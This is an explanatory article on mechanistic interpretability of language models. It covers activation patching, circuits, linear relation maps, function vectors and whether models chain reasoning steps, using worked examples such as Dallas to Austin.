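# Modular and circuit-based explanations of language model predictions

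## What are modular and circuit-based explanations of a prediction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Developers choose the training process, but they do not design the procedure the trained network uses to turn a text into scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the network's internal activity. Their explanation of a single prediction can take two forms. A modular explanation describes the prediction as a short sequence of named operations on concepts that the model represents separately. A circuit-based explanation maps the parts of the network that cause the prediction and the connections between them.

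A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the modular explanation, the model first applies the operation "state containing" to Dallas and gets Texas, then applies "capital of" to Texas and gets Austin. Texas is an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the explanation is true only if the model computes it on the way to the answer.

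The circuit-based explanation of the same answer is a graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew one for a nearly identical prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In simplified form, a group of internal units for Dallas excites a group for Texas, and a group for the word "capital" excites a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name groups then both excite a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut that bypasses Texas. The researchers labelled and grouped the units by hand, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

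Those labels make the Dallas graph easy to read as two steps. But the nodes in many circuits are identified only by location, such as "attention head 6 in layer 9", so a reader learns which part feeds which but not what any of them represents.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each token position then keeps a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does no processing of its own; it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of *Localizing Circuits for Deductive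 Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell,j}$$

where $a_{\ell,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron).

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At position $i$, it adds $W_O \sum_k A_{i,k} W_V x_k$ to the stream, where $k$ ranges over the positions the head can attend to and $x_k$ is the stream at position $k$. The head computes the weights $A_{i,k}$, which determine how much it copies from each position. What it copies depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed in training. At least one head must copy information forward in the Dallas prompt, because the model has to produce its answer at the word "is" and the city's name appears earlier.

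An MLP block transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as bringing relevant information to a position and MLP blocks as refining and enriching it there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one whole MLP block.

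A concept such as Texas doesn't necessarily have its own neuron or head. Single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in their 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property or concept. How far the activation vector extends along the Texas direction measures how strongly "Texas" is present, and many neurons contribute to that.

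A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, a plane can represent two features as perpendicular arrows that do not interfere. It can represent three if the arrows are 120 degrees apart, but then a feature active at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues expect strong pressure towards superposition in the residual stream because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them must pass information through it.

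### Ablation and activation patching

A feature that activates for Texas might have no influence on the answer, so researchers intervene to find out. In ablation, they replace a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and see what changes. This test is imprecise because the same activations carry many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it concerns a place, and which place it is. If the answer changes, the loss of any of these facts could be the reason.

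Activation patching is more selective than ablation, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over ablation in most situations. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while replacing a chosen activation with the saved one. Suppose the prompts name Dallas and Oakland, and the chosen activation is the output of one attention head at the word "is". With invented numbers, the logits might be as follows.

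| Run | Austin | Sacramento | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| Oakland prompt | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Dallas prompt, head output from the Oakland run | 13 | 11 | +2 |

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the indirect effect of a unit as the measured quantity in the normal run minus the same quantity after the intervention. Here the effect is 6 − 2 = 4, a third of the gap of 12 between the two prompts. The model still answers "Austin" after the intervention, so a test that only counted right answers would have missed the head's effect.

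Probabilities mislead in a different way, because equal changes in the logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If Austin and Sacramento are the only candidates, the drop in logit difference from +6 to +2 takes Austin from 99.8% to 88%. A further drop of the same size, to −2, would take it to 12%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this reason, since components add to the stream and so contribute roughly additively to the difference. They also advise checking the individual logits, since a patch that merely damaged the run could also shrink the difference. In the table, Austin's logit has fallen and Sacramento's has risen, which suggests that the head carries information about the city.

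Which components patching identifies depends on the pair of prompts. The word "capital" appears in both prompts above, so comparing them cannot reveal the components that handle it. To find them, the researcher would keep Dallas and change the question, for example to one about the largest city in the state.

Patching a single direction rather than a whole component carries the extra risk that the patch changes the answer as hoped even though the model does not use that direction to represent the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the prompts but is not used by any later layer, while the other affects the output but does not distinguish the prompts.

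### Three requirements for a modular explanation

Interventions make it possible to falsify the claim that a model "finds the state, then finds its capital." The claim has to meet three requirements.

1. The concept can change while the operation stays the same. Replacing Texas with California inside the model should leave "capital of" intact and turn the answer into Sacramento.
2. The operation applies to other concepts. A mechanism that turns Texas into Austin and does nothing sensible with Ohio or Georgia is a stored fact, and calling it "capital of" would promise too much.
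3. The steps occur in the stated order. The model has to compute Texas first and then use it to get Austin. If Dallas raised the score of Austin directly and Texas appeared only as a by-product, the two-step account would be false even with both concepts present.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a clear case of independent variation in a model that answers questions about images. The model's task was to name a shape in the language of the question. Patching one set of heads from a run with another image and another language made the model name the other image's shape in 82.0% of cases, and never changed the language of the answer. Patching a different set of 16 heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases, and never made the model name the other image's shape. Random sets of heads of the same size had neither effect. This is evidence for the first requirement, since the concept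 and the language can vary independently, but it doesn't show whether any chain of steps occurred in a particular order.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the order of operations. It treats an interpretation as a program of human-readable operations. Each operation on its own must match the corresponding part of the network, and so must every sequence of operations that starts at the beginning of the program. The sequences are tested too because small errors in single steps can compound.

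Predictions can meet the requirements in part. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that replacing Texas with California produced Sacramento, but the shortcut was also active. The two-step account therefore correctly describes one route to the answer but omits the other.

### Circuits, necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is defined as part of the graph of a model's computation, without reference to concepts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the full graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one is an input to the other. A circuit is a subgraph that contains the input and output nodes and some of the edges between them. The rest of the graph is its complement. Other researchers, including Lindsey and colleagues, use neurons or features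 as nodes, and the same definition applies.

Any subgraph fits this description, so the interesting claim is that the circuit is responsible for some behaviour. This requires it to be both sufficient and necessary. The circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the researcher cuts every edge outside it and fills the gaps with zeros or with activations from a different prompt. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the researcher cuts the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Faithfulness here means how closely the isolated circuit's outputs match the full model's on the task. A circuit can match those outputs well even if its intermediate steps differ from the full model's.

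Shi and colleagues turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests. The tests require that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example, that the performance of the complement (the model without the circuit) be statistically independent of the full model's, and that the circuit have no superfluous edges. Two circuits hard-coded into synthetic models passed all three. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two passed none, though all four were still far from random subgraphs. In practice, published circuits approach the ideal of being "necessary and sufficient" to varying degrees.

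Single units can also be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and the direction of the patch determines which is tested. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into the original run, to test whether a unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into the altered run, to test whether the unit is sufficient to restore it.

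Noising and denoising can disagree. In a toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which responds to the combination of both words. When the altered prompt consists of random words, noising identifies both the head and the neuron as important, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because the word "Peace" is still missing, while the neuron's restored activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

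Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two heads can do a job, the behaviour persists when only one is noised, so neither looks necessary. Trained models contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment showed less than a third of the original head's true effect.

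### Two senses of "modular"

The word "modular" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a system's concepts and operations can change separately (independent variation), or that different functions occupy different parts of the network (physical separation). Cognitive science has a similar distinction. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of the field, distinguishes mental faculties as capacities from faculties as the structures on which those capacities depend. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), argue that a module should be defined by the operations it performs on its information, and they reject fixed location in the brain as a criterion.

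Ordinary software shows why independent variation does not require physical separation. Consider this program:

```
def look_up(table, key):
    return table[key]

def state_containing(city):
    return look_up(STATES, city)

def capital_of(state):
    return look_up(CAPITALS, state)

capital_of(state_containing("Dallas"))
```

It meets all three requirements. A user can replace Dallas with Oakland, apply `capital_of` to any state in the table, and see Texas appear before Austin. Both operations call the same subroutine, `look_up`, so deleting it disables both. A researcher who had only that result might conclude that the program has no separate operations. The two calls differ in the information they pass to `look_up`.

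The analogy with a program is limited because a program can call a subroutine twice in succession, whereas a transformer goes through each layer once to produce a token. A step that depends on an earlier step has to use a later layer, so the same component cannot carry out both steps of the Dallas chain within one prediction. Components are instead shared across prompts. For example, one head might help find the capital of Texas in one prompt and the currency of Japan in another.

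A program can just as easily have parts that are physically separate but do not vary independently. A list of rules, one for each complete question, would keep "Dallas, capital" and "Oakland, capital" in separate blocks of code. Deleting a block would spoil exactly one answer, but the program would have no concept of a state and no operation it could apply to a new city. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) reported something similar in experiments on synthetic tasks. Typical networks put different functions into different weights, but they did not reuse the same weights when a task needed the same function twice.

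Ablation is the natural test for physical separation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses it with a looser standard, under which two functions may count as separate if they occupy different subspaces of a layer, even when every neuron takes part in both. Below, "modular explanation" always means one whose operations can vary independently. Whether those operations also occupy separate parts of the network must be tested empirically.

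### What each explanation is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs or to achieve other practical goals. By that standard, a modular explanation is useful because it applies to new inputs. Anyone who knows that the model finds the state and then its capital can predict the answer for Oakland without running the model. They can also predict certain mistakes, since a model that placed Kansas City, Missouri, in Kansas would answer "Topeka". Mueller and colleagues give a higher-stakes example, in which a model may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic or because the request mentions a demographic group. Both mechanisms produce the same refusal, but they lead to different behaviour on harmless requests that mention the group.

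Circuits are better suited to locating a cause. If the model answers "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt, the circuit gives a researcher a short list of components to inspect and an order for inspecting them. It is a weaker guide to new inputs, because patching results hold only for the kinds of prompts the researcher tested. For example, the model may not use a circuit found on questions about American states when it answers questions about French regions.

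Making a targeted change to a model, such as correcting one wrong fact or removing one ability, requires both kinds of explanation. The circuit shows where to intervene, and the modular explanation is used to predict what should change and what should stay the same. For example, editing the model's stored capital of Texas should change every answer that depends on that capital, but not its answer about which state contains Dallas. If the edited component is also used for other tasks, the edit may damage them too, and a circuit traced only on the Dallas prompt would not show those other uses.

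## Does a model store concepts and operations separately?

The simplest case is a one-step prediction, such as completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model could store an association between the whole phrase and "Warsaw", or it could represent Poland and "capital of" separately and combine them. If it combines them, the same operation should also turn China into Beijing. Research from 2023 found evidence of such reusable operations in language models, but in different forms: a vector that a late layer adds, a matrix that reads an attribute out of a concept, and a vector that starts a task that other layers carry out.

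### An operation as a shift

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a transformer's final matrix, which produces the logits, to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This ranks the tokens as the model would if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens can work because every layer adds to the same vector. It detects only information that already lies along some token's output direction.

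Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the lens to every layer of models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. Their prompts gave one solved example, such as the capital of Somalia, and then asked for the capital of Poland. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. This pattern, in which the argument rises to the top and the answer then abruptly replaces it, is called argument-then-function processing. It also appeared on average when the models capitalised words or put verbs in the past tense.

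In the Poland prompt, the switch happened when the MLP block of layer 19 added its output to the stream. Merullo and colleagues suspected that this output, a vector $\vec{o}$, did not depend on Poland. If so, adding it to a stream that represents China should produce "Beijing".

To test this, they built prompts that didn't suggest capitals by repeating random words and a country name: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". GPT-2 Medium would normally continue with "China". They replaced the outputs of the last six MLP blocks with the vector from the Poland prompt, and did the same for the other two operations with vectors from those operations' prompts.

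| Operation | Correct answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to capitalised | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the right answer rose without reaching the top. The average rank of the correct capital (computed from reciprocal ranks) rose from about 10th to 3rd. For American states it rose from about 17th to 4th, even though the vector came from a question about a country. The vector can therefore reasonably be called "capital of", but it is seldom enough on its own to make the correct capital the top answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the equivalent test worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capitals and past tenses.

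Ablation gives some evidence that the MLP blocks are also necessary. Merullo and colleagues compared prompts whose answer could be copied from the text with prompts whose answer required a transformation, such as "brown" to "Brown". Removing 24 MLP blocks from BLOOM, the largest model, lowered accuracy by 17% on the copying prompts and by 73%, to 1%, on the transformation prompts.

The mechanism did not appear for every relation. When GPT-2 Medium named a person's nationality, a country's official language or the kind of animal an anaconda is, the argument never became the top prediction in the middle layers. The results for noun plurals were mostly negative too. Yet the model gave the right nationality 73% of the time and the right language 71% of the time, so it must have reached those answers in another way.

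Nationality and language relations, unlike capitals, map many inputs to one answer. A shift handles this badly because adding the same vector to two points doesn't change the distance between them. It can't move Argentina and Mexico to a single point for "Spanish", although they don't have to coincide if only the top token is read out. Merullo and colleagues point out that the older technique of word-vector arithmetic fails on the same kinds of relation.

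### An operation as a matrix

A matrix can merge points that a shift would keep apart. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that a model answers many factual questions with approximately

$$\text{object} = W \times \text{subject} + b$$

where "subject" is the stream at the last token of the subject's name in an intermediate layer, and "object" is the final state from which the model reads the answer. Each relation has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$.

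For a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let Argentina be (1, 2), Mexico (3, 2) and Brazil (2, −1). In the output, let the first coordinate be the score of "Spanish" and the second the score of "Portuguese". The relation "official language" could then be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For Argentina, $W$ gives (2, −2), and adding $b$ gives (2, −1), so the answer is "Spanish". Mexico gives the same result because it differs from Argentina only in the first coordinate, which the zeros in the first column of $W$ remove. Brazil gives (−1, 2), which is "Portuguese". A matrix for "capital of" could use the first coordinate.

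Hernandez and colleagues did not train $W$ on question and answer pairs. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. If $F$ is the model's own computation from subject to object, then near a known subject $s_0$

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$$

so $W = J$ and $b = F(s_0) - J s_0$. They averaged both over eight examples of the relation. They also multiplied $W$ by a constant greater than 1, because the averaged matrix underestimated how strongly the output changes.

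Each map received two scores. Faithfulness was the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model gave the same first token, so it measured only outputs. Causality was the share of cases in which the map could be run backwards to edit the subject. In the example, changing Argentina's answer to "Portuguese" requires a change of (−3, 3) in the output. The smallest edit that does this subtracts 3 from Argentina's second coordinate and leaves the first coordinate, and anything stored there, unchanged.

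For 48% of the 47 relations tested, a linear map reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. Maps that only added a vector did worse than maps that included a matrix. No linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on "CEO of", although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Superficially similar facts can therefore need different explanations, and finding a good map for capitals gives no reason to expect one for CEOs.

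*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* complicates the idea that some operations are linear and others are not. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the map for capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time and the map for a person's father 7.5%. To predict these scores without using the relation, they gave the model the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a country or person in the gap. They then used an adaptation of the Jacobian lens and measured how highly this readout ranked the model's answers to the actual questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

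On their interpretation, a linear map works when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. Poland's vector would contain Warsaw before the prompt has named any relation, and "capital of" would select it. With the shift in GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, a late MLP block seems to produce the capital. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the two mechanisms interact, but they speculate that the model uses the shift when it has copied the country's name forward without first adding facts about the country.

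Rohweder and colleagues also split each map into its two parts, a constant $b$ and a term that depends on the subject. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the complete map for "capital" gave the correct answer for 12. When they kept its constant but took the subject term from the map for "largest city", the result still gave 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. For "largest city", the same exchange reduced the correct answers from 12 to 8. So the constant mostly determines which attribute the map produces, and the subject term determines whose attribute it is. A modular explanation requires this kind of independent variation, but the experiment showed it only in a linear approximation of the model.

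Scores that count only the first token need some caution. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B gave "University" as the first token for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about the particular university.

### An operation as a trigger

A prompt can also define an operation by example: "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" calls for an antonym without using the word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the operation inside models given such prompts.

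1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with several solved examples and a final query. Average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Patch one head's average into these runs and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Average that effect over many tasks, keep the heads with the largest effects (ten in GPT-J), and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the task's function vector, $v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$, where $A$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$.
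4. Add $v_t$ to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, and count the correct answers.

The new prompt could be a single word with no examples. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J gave the intended answer to 5.5% of these prompts without the function vector and 57.5% with it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only queries that the models had answered correctly when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means' with the antonym of x in 1.5% of cases without the vector and 55.2% with it.

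Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than being the procedure itself. Adding the vector in a late layer has little effect, which suggests that the layers after the injection point have to carry out the procedure.

Function vectors could work partly by making a whole class of answers more likely. Under the logit lens, the country-to-capital vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and making every capital more likely might be enough when the prompt already names the country. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched the originals only in their top 100 decoded tokens. The substitute for capitals kept much of the effect, with accuracy falling from 83.2% to 58.1%, but accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The English-to-French vector decodes to nonsense but still produced correct translations 44.7% of the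 time. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) takes its title from this mismatch between what function vectors do and what the logit lens can decode.

Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first item", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first item". GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, 15% with one extracted directly from the combined task, and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic gave only 6% for translating the last item into French, so selecting an item and transforming it are separable for some transformations but not all.

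Later work found limits to this idea. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared injecting the summed vector into GPT-2 small with injecting each head's contribution separately at that head's own layer. Separate injection scored 0.570 on average and the summed vector 0.442, so summing loses some of the effect. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors failed on prompts without examples in Google's Gemma 3 models, possibly because the injected signal was too small relative to the models' residual streams. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) calls current explanations of why such vectors work preliminary.

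*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that successful injection does not distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation whose effect depends on its input. Telling them apart requires experiments that vary several parts of a task independently.

### Functions and languages in code

Programs suit such experiments because the same function can be written in many programming languages and checked by running it. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent what a program computes separately from the language it is written in.

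The researchers first needed a place to intervene. Their prompts each described a program and ended with a suffix, a formatting instruction that was the same for every task. Attention heads at later positions read two vectors from each earlier position: a key, which helps set the attention weight, and a value, which the head copies. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they blocked attention to the description, so the model had to write the program from the keys and values at the suffix. They tested 26 models on 31 tasks in each of ten languages. The models that were best at coding kept much of their performance.

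Call the state at the suffix $Z$, the function $f$ and the language $\lambda$. The hypothesis is that

$$Z(f, \lambda) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda)$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all tasks. If this holds, the difference between two functions is the same in every language. To change a function $f$ into $f^*$ in Java, a researcher can therefore estimate the edit from other languages:

$$\Delta_F = \underset{\lambda' \neq \text{Java}}{\text{mean}} \left[ \bar{Z}(f^*, \lambda') - \bar{Z}(f, \lambda') \right]$$

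Here $\bar{Z}$ is an average over prompts for the same task. Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three tests.

- **Transport** changes one part of a complete task. The prompt asks for the sum of a number's digits in Java, the edit replaces "sum" with "product", and the model should write a product function that is still in Java.
- **Installation** supplies a missing part. The prompt names Java but no function, and the edit provides the function.
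- **Composition** supplies both. The prompt names neither a function nor a language, and the researchers add a function edit and a language edit that they estimated separately. To get a digit product in Haskell, they can use a function edit from prompts that never mention Haskell and a language edit from prompts that never ask for a product.

They ran the tests on the three models that had done best with the description blocked (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and on RWKV-7, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory state. They used four functions that the models could write from the suffix alone, and counted an attempt as successful only if the program passed six unit tests. Edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the target language. Composing a function with a language remained reliable. They could also change whether the program used recursion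 or a loop, but composing this third factor with the other two was much harder. Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, showed no comparable effects.

A harder variant tested modifications such as "square each digit first". The researchers estimated each modification from other functions, languages and wordings, then applied it to a function it had never been paired with. This edit produced the correct program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen, and 71 and 48 in the two Gemma models. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced the correct program. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the faulty program still visibly contained the modification. Evidently, an operation can be reused far outside the context it came from, but less reliably than if the model simply added the parts together.

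The separation is imperfect in other ways. When the researchers transferred "use iteration" from a Haskell prompt to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell. The edits also worked less often on paraphrased prompts. Christensen and colleagues cite as related evidence *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), in which instructions and solved examples relied on largely distinct function-vector mechanisms. In Mistral-Small-3.2, the edits at the suffix mostly failed.

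### Why prediction alone does not guarantee a reusable state

A model can make the same predictions whether it stores a shared operation once or separately for each language, but storing it once saves space. Suppose the operation takes 10 dimensions and each of 20 languages takes 5. Storing a copy for every language requires 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while storing one shared copy requires 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

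Christensen and colleagues made an artificial dataset with three functions and eight languages to see whether training produces the shared version. The function determined the pattern of symbols, and the language determined which tokens stood for them. In one function, for example, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. They trained two kinds of small transformer to predict the next token. Each layer of the windowed kind could attend only to the current position and the seven before it, while each layer of the dense kind could attend to the whole text.

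The windowed and dense models both reached losses within 0.001 nats of the theoretical optimum, but on the composition test the windowed model succeeded in 99% of trials and the dense model in 9%. The dense model scored 8% when it was given the full task and then denied access to the description, because its suffix held little information about the task.

This is probably because a windowed model has to carry the task information forward before the description leaves its attention window, whereas a dense model can attend to the description at any point. Attention may not be the only cause, since one model had eight layers and the other had four. The dense model may also still represent functions and languages separately somewhere other than the suffix. A failed edit is therefore evidence only against separate representation at the edited location, and the same applies to the failure in Mistral-Small-3.2.

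### Does an injected vector use the model's normal route?

Function vectors and the edits to code models can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces it. A vector can make a model produce capitals, but the model might normally produce them another way. A large enough intervention might also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the task.

The usual control is to inject other vectors of the same size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used this control because function vectors that work are often much larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. In a Llama model, the correct function vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the correct vector had an effect of 0.544, but three other structured vectors had effects between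 0.612 and 0.665. Only a random vector was clearly weaker, at 0.175, so a random control alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

In the same experiments, the researchers tested what the vector changes by keeping the task but reassigning its output labels. The unedited models followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not reverse. It should have reversed if the vector had switched on the operation itself, so the result fits better with the vector pushing the model towards particular output words.

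The code experiments answer the objection better, because their edits are differences between states that the model forms naturally, and because the unedited state is enough to write the program when the description is blocked. But one comparison suggests that the model often doesn't rely on this state when the description is available. Christensen and colleagues showed Gemma-4-31B a program and asked for the same function again. The model copied the program word for word in 39 of 40 cases when it could look back at it. When the program was blocked, it wrote a correct version in 31 cases, none of them identical to the original. Transplanting the suffix state into a new prompt gave nearly the same result, with 32 correct and none identical. The transplant therefore reproduced how Gemma behaves when it cannot look back, not how it normally behaves. RWKV-7 has no earlier positions to reread,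 and its transplanted state produced an identical copy in 35 of 40 cases, the same as in a normal run.

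## Does a model chain operations to reach an answer?

A model that has a reusable "capital of" operation may still complete the Dallas prompt from a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers can test for this by replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changes to "Sacramento" if the model chains its operations, but stays "Austin" if it relies on the direct association.

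Lindsey and colleagues got "Sacramento" from this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a single prompt doesn't show how often the model chains operations. The swap can also mislead. If the answer stays "Austin", the researcher may have edited the wrong place. If it changes to "Sacramento", the California vector may already have contained the answer, as Rohweder and colleagues' results suggest. A convincing test therefore needs many prompts, a reliable way to find the intermediate concept, and a check that the swapped-in vector doesn't already contain the answer.

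### Knowing both steps is not enough

If a model always chained its operations, it would answer a two-step question correctly whenever it could answer both steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, checked whether models do this on 18 tasks. Each task combines two functions, going from an input $x$ to an intermediate $f(x)$ and then to the answer $g(f(x))$. For example, $f$ might map a book to its author and $g$ the author to a year of birth. Other tasks asked for the capital of the country where a landmark stands, the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, or twice the sum of a number and 10.

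Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input. The examples showed only inputs and answers, so the prompt for the book task listed titles and years without mentioning authors. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not name the two functions in the prompt because doing so might push the model towards the two-step method. The Dallas prompt, by contrast, states both operations.

The compositionality gap is the share of examples a model gets wrong among those where it answers every step correctly when asked separately. Press and colleagues described it in 2022 for the GPT-3 models. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on a subset of four tasks.

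| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. With an explicit instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. The reasoning models' results are weaker evidence about chains inside a single prediction, because these models can write down the intermediate answer and read it back. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

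The gap shows that models don't chain operations reliably, but a model may still complete the first step without using the result. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite earlier work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models resolve the two steps in different layers and at different token positions. If a model resolves the first step too late, the intermediate concept may appear after the layers that could have used it.

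### Answers with and without a readable intermediate

To find out how models reach correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter Llama. At each layer, they recorded the reciprocal rank of the input, the intermediate and the answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. They measured the intermediate's presence by its highest reciprocal rank in any layer. Twelve tasks had at least ten examples in which the model got both steps and the combination right.

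Averaged over these examples, the intermediate peaked between the input and the answer, as expected if the model chains operations. Results for individual tasks differed greatly from the average and from each other.

| Task | Example | Readable intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico | In nearly every example |
| Film to director, then year of birth | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | In almost no example |
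| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | Varies between examples |

In 82% of examples, the intermediate result either ranked first or second at some layer, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional processing, or never entered the top ten, which they call direct processing. The figure was between 77% and 85% in four other Llama and OLMo models.

The model was not clearly more accurate when it processed a task compositionally. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate result explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). The intermediate result also appeared in many cases where the model answered incorrectly, so the model can complete the first step and still fail at the second.

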